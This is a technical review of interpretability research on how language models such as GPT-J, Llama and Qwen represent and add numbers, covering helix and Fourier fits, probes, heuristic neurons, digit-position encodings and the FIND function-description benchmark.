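To fit C, Kantamneni and Tegmark first used principal component analysis to reduce the activations on the token a to 100 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the 900 coefficients that best map the nine terms to those 100 dimensions, and converted the result back to the full 4,096. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its activations on a can't depend on b, and there are only 100 different sets of activations. The reduction therefore loses nothing, because 100 points span at most 99 dimensions around their mean.

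### Patching in the fitted values

To test whether GPT-J uses the quantities in the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix's value for a into a sum with a different first number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer a + b, averaged over 100 pairs of sums the model could solve.

They compared the helix with the real activations and three rival fits. One had the circles but no line, another was a polynomial with powers of a up to a⁹, and the third kept the first nine principal components of the real activations. They also repeated the test on five other tasks. Each figure below is the largest rise at any layer:

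| Task | Real activations | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

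On addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activations. The most informative comparison is with principal components, which explain as much of the variance as any nine-dimensional fit can. The helix explains no more variance than they do, and probably less, yet it keeps more of what GPT-J uses to add.

The linear term contributes surprisingly little, perhaps partly because the regression can use the period-100 sine in its place. Between 0 and 99, that sine and a straight line have a correlation of −0.78. This makes it hard to tell from the data how much of a number's size GPT-J stores on a line and how much on a large circle.

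Several controls support the result. The helix still beat the principal components on held-out numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the activations for 37 might be labeled 82, the helix had no meaningful effect. This shows that the formula isn't flexible enough to work on any set of 100 points. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing all the activations on that token. Kantamneni and Tegmark also repeated the main patching test on Pythia and Llama, where the helix and the circles beat the other fits in most comparisons.

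The helix does worse than nine principal components on rounded division, multiplication by 1.5 and the simple equation. The gap for the equation is small enough to be noise, but the other two gaps are not. Apart from the equation, every prompt for GPT-J has the same words before a, so the activations on a must be identical for all of those tasks. Yet the same helical fit to these activations keeps 86% of their effect on addition and only 66% of their effect on multiplication by 1.5. GPT-J evidently uses something in the activations on a that the helix misses when it multiplies.

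Patching also helps to explain why a straight line isn't enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997. When they added numbers by adding their positions on this line, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Two independent errors of that size combine to about 2.2, and rounding then gives the right answer only about 18% of the time. Circles tolerate errors better because neighbouring numbers are far apart on the circles with short periods.

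GPT-J's mistakes follow the same pattern. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% exactly 10 too high. These answers match the correct one on cycles of period 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for signs that missed carries caused the errors and found none.

### A formula for single neurons

The helix describes thousands of activations together, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also wanted a formula for individual neurons at the last token, the equals sign, where GPT-J produces its answer. In their account, attention heads in the early and middle layers copy the helices for a and b to this token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, as in the Clock algorithm, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, replacing the last token's activations with a nine-term helix in a + b worked better than replacing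 them with 27 principal components.

A neuron's preactivation is a weighted sum of the residual stream. If the stream consists of helices in a, b and a + b, the preactivation has to be a sum of the same lines and waves:

N(a, b) = Σ over t [ c_t · t + Σ over T c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ]

Here t takes the values a, b and a + b, and T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. The formula has three linear terms with one constant each and twelve waves with two constants each, a height c and a sideways shift d, for a total of 27 constants per neuron.

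Only 23 of the parameters are independent. The linear term in a + b is redundant because it is already covered by the linear terms in a and b. Three of the shifts are also redundant, because shifting a wave of period 2 only rescales it at whole numbers. The form is less of a guess than the helix was, since it follows from the helix and the network's architecture.

GPT-J has about 459,000 neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each one's effect on the answer and kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons. With the others fixed at their average values, the model still got 80% of the sums right. They then replaced the preactivations of the 4,587 neurons with the fitted values, which gave roughly 75% of the performance obtained with the real values. If performance here means accuracy, the model got about 60% of the sums right with the fitted values.

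Overfitting is hardly a concern with 27 constants and 10,000 measured values per neuron, but the formula still fails to recover a quarter of the performance. It fitted the most important neurons best, so the loss may come from many small errors in the others. Some neurons could also follow periods or shapes that the formula lacks. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) plots a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B with a bell-shaped tuning curve that peaks near 18, and another with a monotonic curve. Both curves are almost the same for numerals and number words, such as "17" and "seventeen", so these neurons respond to the number rather than its written form. The four-period formula would fit a narrow bell poorly because it has no waves with periods between 10 and 100.

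The formula covers only the input side of each neuron. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a neuron's effect on the answer scores was also periodic, but simple trigonometric functions didn't fit it well.

### Larger numbers and other quantities

GPT-J's representations of numbers have a break at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that three-digit numbers are in a different part of activation space, and they restrict the helix to two-digit inputs.

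However, the sums go up to 198, and the periodic terms of a helix in a + b are the same for sums that are 100 apart, such as 37 and 137, so only the linear term distinguishes them. GPT-J seems to have another way to distinguish such sums, because many of its neurons affect the answer scores with a period of about 200. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this separates answers below 100 from those above, but their formula doesn't include that period.

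A straight line may also be the wrong shape over a wider range of numbers. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 40 to 80. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that such a scale explained 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances between number representations, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a line can fit a limited range well but fail on larger numbers.

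Researchers have since found helix-like shapes for quantities other than the numbers in a sum. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the representation of years in Llama-3.1-8B as a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examines how the same model represents the number of characters in the current line of text. Two principal components rotate as the count rises, while a third increases almost steadily. The study then uses an idealized helix as a target in further training. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found related curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character counts.

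### The neurons that combine two numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not isolate the step that turns helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspected that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small modular networks, but they couldn't find the multiplication those identities require. The evidence for the a + b helix was weaker in Llama than in the other two models. They thought the reason might be Llama's gated neurons, which compute two preactivations, apply a nonlinear function to one and multiply the result by the other.

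Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found much of the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B. To locate the directions in the residual stream that carry the sum, they searched for a small set that changes the answer predictably when swapped between prompts. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to those directions. Only 28 did so strongly, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

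The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in a group are active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and their combined output is an arrow in the plane for their period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the arrow for period 5 points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The arrow for period 10 also points to 2, but on a circle with ten positions. The original helix does not include periods 20 and 50. The drop to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

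Gating lets a neuron multiply two signals. One neuron has a gate that responds when the hour in a question about clock times is a multiple of five. Its other preactivation responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product is large only when both conditions hold. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between their preactivations in this way in questions about hours, weekdays or months. In plain addition, though, all 28 respond to both numbers through both preactivations. Feucht and colleagues have shown where Llama combines the numbers, but they describe the neurons' patterns without fitting an equation to them. It is still a conjecture that Llama uses the identity for cos(a + b) in plain addition.

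Surprisingly, Llama also uses these neurons for months. To answer "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of 12 and could answer by rotating that circle. Copying the relevant activations from the month question into an addition prompt makes Llama output 14. For month questions that Llama answered wrongly, the same test still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

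Feucht and colleagues tested the sinusoidal fits out of distribution. They fitted sines and cosines to activations on addition prompts only, then used the fitted directions to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked, but they had to scale the waves to ten times their normal size, which suggests that these features don't fully control the result. Copying the activations for a sum of 14 into an addition prompt also raised the score for the answer 114, as expected if the copied activations determine the last two digits but not the hundreds.

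### One circle per digit

The helix treats 37 as a single quantity. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed a separate circle for each digit instead:

circle(d) = [cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)]

For the last digit, the digit formula is exactly the period-10 part of the helix. The two proposals differ for the tens digit. The digit formula puts every number from 30 to 39 at 108° and then jumps to 144° at 40. The helix's period-100 circle moves by 3.6° with every number, so 30 is at 108°, 37 at 133.2° and 39 at 140.4°.

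These formulas are hard to tell apart with an ordinary fit, because a smooth wave of period 100 explains about 97% of the variance in the stepped version from 0 to 99. They are easiest to tell apart at the step from 39 to 40, where the digit formula predicts a change ten times as large as the helix does.

Levy and Geva fitted their circles to the numbers up to 2,000 and read all the digits of held-out numbers correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Every other base was far less accurate. A single circle for the whole number, with a position for each of 2,000 values, gave the right number less than 1% of the time. The helix never relies on one large circle to identify a number exactly, so this result isn't evidence against it.

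Their causal evidence is weaker than their fits. They flipped the circle for one digit, which should change that digit by 5 (turning 375 into 325, for example). Llama gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and was at least close in about half. The model may have other representations of the same number, or it may have passed some information on before the intervention.

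Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) that the MLPs also handle digits separately to some extent. They identified neurons whose activations depend on the units, tens or hundreds digit of a sum, then swapped the activations of one such group between two prompts. For example, when they replaced the activations of the units neurons for 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the model answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were at most 33.5%.

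A helix with periods up to 100 has no cycle for the hundreds digit, so it would need at least one more period to represent that digit. In Llama 3 8B, the groups of neurons contain on average 60% of the neurons in the layers concerned, far more than the 28 adding neurons. The main experiments avoided sums with carries, where the digits can't be independent.

### Numbers longer than one token

Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999 but splits longer numbers into several tokens. Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B use a separate token for each digit of a number. When a number is split, a formula fitted to one token describes only part of it, and the model has to combine the parts.

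Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, examined this with a more flexible sinusoidal fit. People again chose the form, but an optimizer chose the frequencies. The fit takes up to 100 weighted sums x_j of the activations and gives each candidate number n from 0 to 999 a score:

score(n) = Σ x_j · A_j · sin(f_j · n + φ_j)

Choosing the number with the highest score recovered unseen numbers with over 90% accuracy at most layers in six models from three families, but accuracy was lower at the first and last layers. Fits from one middle layer also worked on others, so the representation stays much the same as the number passes through the model.

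The choice of prompts matters more than earlier researchers assumed. Fits trained on arithmetic templates did poorly on numbers in ordinary sentences, while fits trained on ordinary sentences worked on both kinds of prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark used one fixed prompt per model, so their fitted constants may not carry over to a number in a news article, even if the helical form does.

When a number spans several tokens, the activation at the last token also carries information about the earlier ones. In a small Llama model, Štefánik and colleagues could read the previous token's value from the last token's activation with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which in Llama means a billion or more, and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A formula for such an activation would have to add up several sets of waves, one for each token, and would still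 miss the beginning of a long number.

They also tested whether the sinusoidal patterns matter for harder arithmetic. On problems that a model had got wrong, they nudged its activations towards the pattern for the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Although the intervention requires knowing the answer in advance, it shows that these patterns influence results beyond addition.

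Carries become the main difficulty when a model writes a long answer one digit at a time. It starts with the leftmost digit, so it has to estimate the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with sums of three ten-digit numbers. They proposed that the model tracks a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

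Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the hundreds digit of the correct answer, 651.

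Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and Φ were 1.51, the estimate would almost always fall between 1 and 2. If Φ were 1.95, the estimate would exceed 2 about 31% of the time, and the digit would be one too high. As this assumption implies, errors cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. A two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations also supports the assumption, because the activations form clusters by output digit and their position between clusters changes smoothly with Φ.

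Qwen's off-by-one errors are quite different from GPT-J's errors of exactly 10, which carries didn't seem to cause. GPT-J produces its whole answer as one token, so its most common mistake is an answer with the correct last digit but the wrong size. Qwen has to estimate size again at every digit, because the carry potential is the total of everything to the right, measured in units of the current column. For long numbers, a separate estimate of magnitude for each digit may have to replace the helix's single linear term.

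## Why a visible period does not show what a network uses

Three of the helix's four periods match peaks in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's number representations. These peaks are weaker evidence than they seem that GPT-J uses those periods. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system trained on ordinary text that they examined, including some that barely distinguish between last digits. As in the last two sections, people proposed all the formulas discussed here.

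### Peaks without remainders

Fu and colleagues studied embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. They compared transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older word vectors such as GloVe. The peaks appeared in all of them. They even appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often. If 370 and 380 are both more common than the numbers between them, the counts rise every ten numbers.

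A list of counts has a period of 10, but it hardly separates 373 from 377. To find out whether an embedding does, the team trained linear probes. For each possible remainder of n after division by T, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and the largest sum gives its guess. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

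The scores below are κ multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Each embedding had 1,024 entries and there were only 1,000 numbers, so a linear classifier could fit almost any labelling of the numbers it was trained on. The scores therefore come from numbers held out of training.

For the main comparison, the team trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a running memory. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a memory. Muon and AdamW are two optimizers for training networks. These are the scores for reading off the last digit (T = 10):

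| Network | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

The Transformer's score of 85.4 means that the probe got about 87% of last digits right. The probe did no better than chance on the LSTM, although the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the Transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, so the model may have learned little about numbers beyond how common they are.

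The LSTM was also smaller than the others, with 232 million parameters against the Transformer's 320 million. Size probably isn't the explanation, because cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, while adding residual connections did. These connections add a layer's input to its output. With them, the LSTM reached a κ of 85 for odd and even numbers and 39 for the last digit.

### The theorem

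Fu and colleagues proved a theorem about this gap. Let Φ be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. For T = 10, these frequencies correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ is zero, no linear probe can find n mod T better than chance.
2. However large Φ is, there are embeddings with that much power for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than a tiny margin.

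In short, power at a period is necessary for reading off the remainder but isn't sufficient.

Their example for the second part gives each number a single value instead of a vector:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

Here r is the remainder of n after division by T, and m is the number of whole times T goes into n. Take T = 2, so that r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and set A = 2:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
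|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) with B = 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| e(n) with B = 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

In the first row, a cut-off at 1 separates the even numbers from the odd ones perfectly. In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best single cut-off classifies only five of the eight correctly. With 1,000 numbers, it would classify 501 correctly. Yet the power at period 2 is exactly 8 in both rows, and the peak is still visible in the second row because the neighbouring frequency has a power of only 5.3.

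The two rows differ in how widely the values spread within each class. The within-class scatter, which is the variance of the values around their own class average, is 0.0125 in the first row and 11.25 in the second. The between-class scatter, which is the variance of the class averages, is 1 in both rows because the even and odd averages are 2 apart. Classes are easy to separate when the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter is large. This ratio is 80 in the first row and 0.09 in the second.

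The spectrum determines the total between-class and within-class scatter over all the dimensions of an embedding. The between-class total is Φ/N, and the within-class total is the power at all the other frequencies above zero, divided by N. When an embedding has many dimensions, a probe can look for a direction in which the classes are far apart and the spread within them is small. The totals don't determine whether such a direction exists, because they don't show how the scatter is distributed across directions. In the LSTM, the best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter in any direction was about a hundredth of the Transformer's.

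The first part of the theorem holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe the team trained, but not for every linear classifier. In logistic regression, the best-fitting weights are zero if all the class averages are equal. But suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero and there is no power at period 2, yet a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

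### Which training text makes the remainder readable

To find out where readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues trained the same Transformer on altered versions of the text, or restricted which tokens it could see together. All versions had nearly the same spectrum, but their scores for the last digit were very different:

| Version | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view of one another | 77.2 |
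| 64 tokens of context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view of one another | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens of context | 51.7 |
| No number in view of another | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents, in their original order | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the original overall frequencies | chance |

The random numbers in the last row preserve only how common each number is, which was enough to produce the peaks but did not help with the last digit. The other rows suggest that the model learns last digits partly from the surrounding words and partly from nearby numbers.

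The team then trained the original model and the random-number model further on addition, and the original learned much faster. This suggests that readable remainders help, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the random-number model also lacked everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

### Tokens that wrap around

Networks can also learn readable remainders from addition problems alone. The nine-digit sums in the last section produced them, but the three-digit sums did not, because only the longer numbers took up several tokens. With three digits per token, the last token of 123,700 + 456,800 = 580,500 comes from adding 700 and 800. The result is 1,500, so the token holds 500 and the 1 carries over. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. This makes circles useful to a network trained on ordinary addition for the same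 reason they were useful to the small modular networks.

On the nine-digit sums, Fu and colleagues got almost perfect scores for T = 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. On the three-digit sums, even the peaks depended on the optimizer and the random seed. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affected the results on similar problems. On six-digit addition, the remainders were readable when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token.

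A probe could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from a network trained on sums in base 15, but it could read none from a network trained in base 16. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 15 splits into two factors with no common divisor, 3 and 5, while 16 doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because small networks learn sinusoids for prime moduli and for powers of two. The base-16 network may have used waves with other periods, as the networks trained modulo 113 do, and a probe for small remainders would miss those.

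### What a spectrum, a probe and an intervention settle

Fu and colleagues criticize researchers who inspect a Fourier spectrum and conclude that a model has learned modular structure. They cite Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition and the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL by Zhou and colleagues. Four of the five researchers on Fu's paper also worked on the GPT-2-XL study, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

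This criticism goes too far when applied to those studies' main conclusions. Both studies also removed waves and measured the effect on the networks' answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whom the criticism doesn't name, patched in their fitted helix. A peak that only reflected how common each number is would be unlikely to pass such tests. Such a peak would hardly arise in modular addition, because every number occurs about equally often. The criticism is stronger against peaks in embeddings alone, which Zhou and colleagues had reported for many models.

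Each kind of evidence answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A peak at period T | The average vectors for different remainders differ | Whether the remainder of a single number is readable |
| A linear probe that works on held-out numbers | The remainder is readable | Whether the network reads it |
| Worse answers after removing a component | The network depends on something in that component | Whether the formula describes it correctly |
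| Similar answers after inserting fitted values | The formula keeps what later layers need on those prompts | Whether another formula would do as well |

A probe can read a remainder from a network even when there is no sign that the network uses it to add. In Llama 3 8B, a probe finds the remainder after division by 3 almost perfectly, with a κ of 99.8. But the helix has no term with a period of 3, and neither do the 28 adding neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

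A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information is absent. The Transformer scored 85.4 for T = 10 but only 63.5 for T = 5, which is about 71% correct. The last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, so the T = 10 probe gives that remainder correctly at least 87% of the time. The information was therefore present, but in a form that the T = 5 probe couldn't fully use.

For large language models, the gap between peaks and readable remainders seems to be mostly theoretical, at least at the best-known periods. All eight pretrained models tested, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, scored above 98 for T = 2, 5 and 10.

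### Neurons as simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe arithmetic neurons without using waves. They studied two sizes of Llama 3, as well as GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which are also in the helix study. In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and looked for patterns.

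Many neurons seemed to follow a simple rule, called a heuristic. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Other rules concern a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal inputs. No single neuron determines the answer, because their contributions add up. Suppose a second neuron is active when the result ends in 8. For 226 − 68, it and the first neuron would together favour 158, 168 and 178, and a third with a slightly different range could single out 158.

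People defined the types of rule, and a program assigned them to neurons. The program compared the problems that most activated a neuron with those that fit the rule, and accepted the rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. It labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons examined for each operation.

Switching off all the neurons with a given rule reduced accuracy on problems that matched the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The drop was smaller on other problems. The problems the model got wrong matched more of these neurons on average than the ones it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a lack of rules. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller on the problems it got wrong.

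Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Fourier features give "only a partial view" of arithmetic. The two descriptions overlap more than this suggests, because a rule about remainders is itself periodic. A neuron with activation 1 for results ending in 3, and 0 otherwise, follows this formula exactly:

1/10 + ⅕ · [cos x + cos 2x + cos 3x + cos 4x] + 1/10 · cos 5x, where x = 2π(n − 3)/10

If a neuron fires equally on all numbers ending in one particular digit and on no others, its activation is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons includes only periods 10, 5 and 2 from this list, so it would explain 56% of that neuron's variance. With periods 3.33 and 2.5 added, the formula could fit both a tuning curve that is a row of narrow spikes and one that is a smooth wave.

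Rules about ranges are harder to reconcile with the fitted formula. A wave of period 100 that is high from 150 to 180 is also high from 50 to 80, and the formula's linear terms can only partly correct this. Rules also have an advantage for operations other than addition. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the helix was noticeably worse at preserving the information GPT-J uses for multiplication.

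Nikankin and colleagues tested their rules less strictly than Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their formula. They kept only the 200 most important neurons per layer, but those neurons still had their real activations. The result shows which neurons matter, but not how well the rules predict their activations. A label such as "between 150 and 180" doesn't specify an activation to patch in.

### The same neurons in symbols, text and code

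Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether arithmetic heuristic neurons depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code, and identified the most important neurons separately for each format. Many neurons were important in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons in each late layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction.

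They also looked at calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from that circuit's activations. That is plausible, but many of these neurons directly raise the score of the right answer, so copying their activations may have supplied the answer regardless of how the successful run produced it.

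The rules were less stable across the three formats than the neurons were. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same types of rule in all three. The rate was highest for addition, at 53.9%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. So a neuron's rule is far from random, but it partly describes the prompts used to find it. The same caution applies to a fitted wave, since Štefánik and colleagues found that fits from arithmetic templates worked poorly on ordinary sentences.

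The labels also suggest that remainders and sizes both matter. For additions written as equations, Naganna and colleagues counted 808 labels for digit patterns of the result, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range. A single neuron could have several labels.

### A vector for each digit and position

A third description comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They fitted an equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it solved problems such as 7 + −6 · 3. Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, introduced the underlying form in 1987:

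E = W · (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for a symbol, such as the digit 3, and each r is a vector for its position in the expression. The sign ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If the digit 3 had the vector (2, 1) and its position had (1, 3), the products would be 2, 6, 1 and 3. The equation adds the products for all symbols, and the matrix W and the vector b convert the total into the model's activations.

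McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for all of the input except the fixed instructions, in every layer, with values from this equation. The model's accuracy on arithmetic fell by only 2.36 percentage points. They could also edit single digits. Changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 · −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

The equation is in closed form but far from compact. Each symbol vector has 100 entries, each position vector has 50, and each token has 2,880 activations, so W alone has 14.4 million constants in each layer, compared with 900 fitted coefficients for the helix. Training also sets each digit's vector freely, so the equation gives no prediction for a digit that was missing from the fit, whereas the helix can be evaluated at any number.

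In a harder test, the team left certain digits out of certain positions while fitting the equation, then tested it on the missing combinations. The equation should still work if the model combines digits and positions systematically. It did for logic, code and language, but for arithmetic it did not clearly beat a strong baseline. In the runs used to tune the fit, arithmetic accuracy with two missing combinations was 43%, while guessing which digit goes where would give 50%. Noise may explain this result, as McCoy and colleagues say of such failures in general. But for arithmetic, the equation may be closer to a large table of digits and positions than to a general rule.

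None of this conflicts with circles or helices. The equation allows any vector for each digit, so it would fit just as well if the vectors for 0 to 9 lay on a circle. The equation and the heuristics also describe different steps. Replacing 3 with 8 changes the equation's value by the same amount whatever the other factor is, but it changes the correct answer by five times the other factor. The equation can therefore describe how GPT-OSS stores an expression, but the multiplication has to happen elsewhere.

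The waves and the rules are competing explanations where both are meant to describe the neurons that produce the answer. GPT-J would be a good model for comparing them because both groups have analysed it. A researcher could turn each rule into a formula with a fitted height, replace the same neurons' activations with values from either these formulas or the 27-constant sum of waves, and see which version preserves more correct answers on held-out addition problems.

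## Tests on systems whose true formula is known

Nobody knows the true formula for a neuron in GPT-J or in a mouse, so even the candidate that best fits the data may be wrong. A simulation uses a formula that someone wrote, so researchers can compare a proposed formula with the true one as well as with the data. In several such tests, proposed formulas or programs predicted the data almost perfectly but described the system incorrectly.

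### Hidden functions and GPT-4

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of this kind for language models. It contains 2,275 functions designed by people. The language model can't see a function's code, so it chooses inputs, sees the outputs, and proposes a description of the function. For functions of numbers or text strings, it also writes a short program.

The 1,000 numeric functions are the closest to tuning curves. Most are standard forms with random constants, such as a line, a sine wave or a ReLU, and 15% are sums or products of two forms. Some have complications that real activations might also have. About 15% include random noise in their output. In about as many, a nearly constant value replaces the function's output inside or outside some interval, which the language model should report. Another 15% are small neural networks that imitate a standard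 form.

To score a numeric answer, the benchmark compares the model's program g with the hidden function f between −128 and 128:

normalized error = (mean of (f − g)²) / (mean of f²)

An error below 0.1 counts as a success. For verbal descriptions, another language model reads the description and picks the matching example from three, so guessing gives about 33%. These are the success rates when the model chose all its own inputs:

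| Hidden function | What was scored | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Program | 12% | 33% |
| Changes to a text string | Program | 13% | 23% |
| Changes to a text string | Description | 66% | 82% |
| Association with a concept, such as road transport | Description | 39% | 56% |
| Factual relation, such as country to capital | Description | 37% | 78% |

The two versions of Llama 2 wrote a successful program at most 1% of the time and often made up outputs without running the function. For text strings, the gap between 23% and 82% shows how much easier it is to write a plausible description than a working program.

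One of GPT-4's numeric attempts shows a typical error. The hidden function was a smooth step from 9.7 down to 0.7, centred at 5.7:

f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 · tanh(1.065 · (x − 5.7))

GPT-4 found both levels and then requested the output for every whole number from −50 to 50. The output dropped from 8.05 at x = 5 to 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7. Yet GPT-4 wrote a program that places the drop between −6 and 0 and returns 0.7 at x = 5. It didn't check the program against the measurements it already had, whereas a loop like LLM-SR's makes that check for every candidate.

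Despite this mistake, the program would count as a success if the test points were evenly spaced. Its normalized error would be only about 0.04, because the misplaced step affects only a small part of the range. The measure is also lenient because it divides by the mean of f² instead of the variance. For example, a flat line at 20 explains none of the variance of 5 · sin(x) + 20, but its normalized error is 0.03, so it passes easily.

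Local exceptions barely affect the score either. Schwettmann and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes missed small overwritten regions. If the hidden function is |x| except between 10 and 20, where it is always 64, a program that returns |x| everywhere has an error of about 0.02. The 33% success rate therefore includes answers that miss part of the function, and possibly some with the wrong form.

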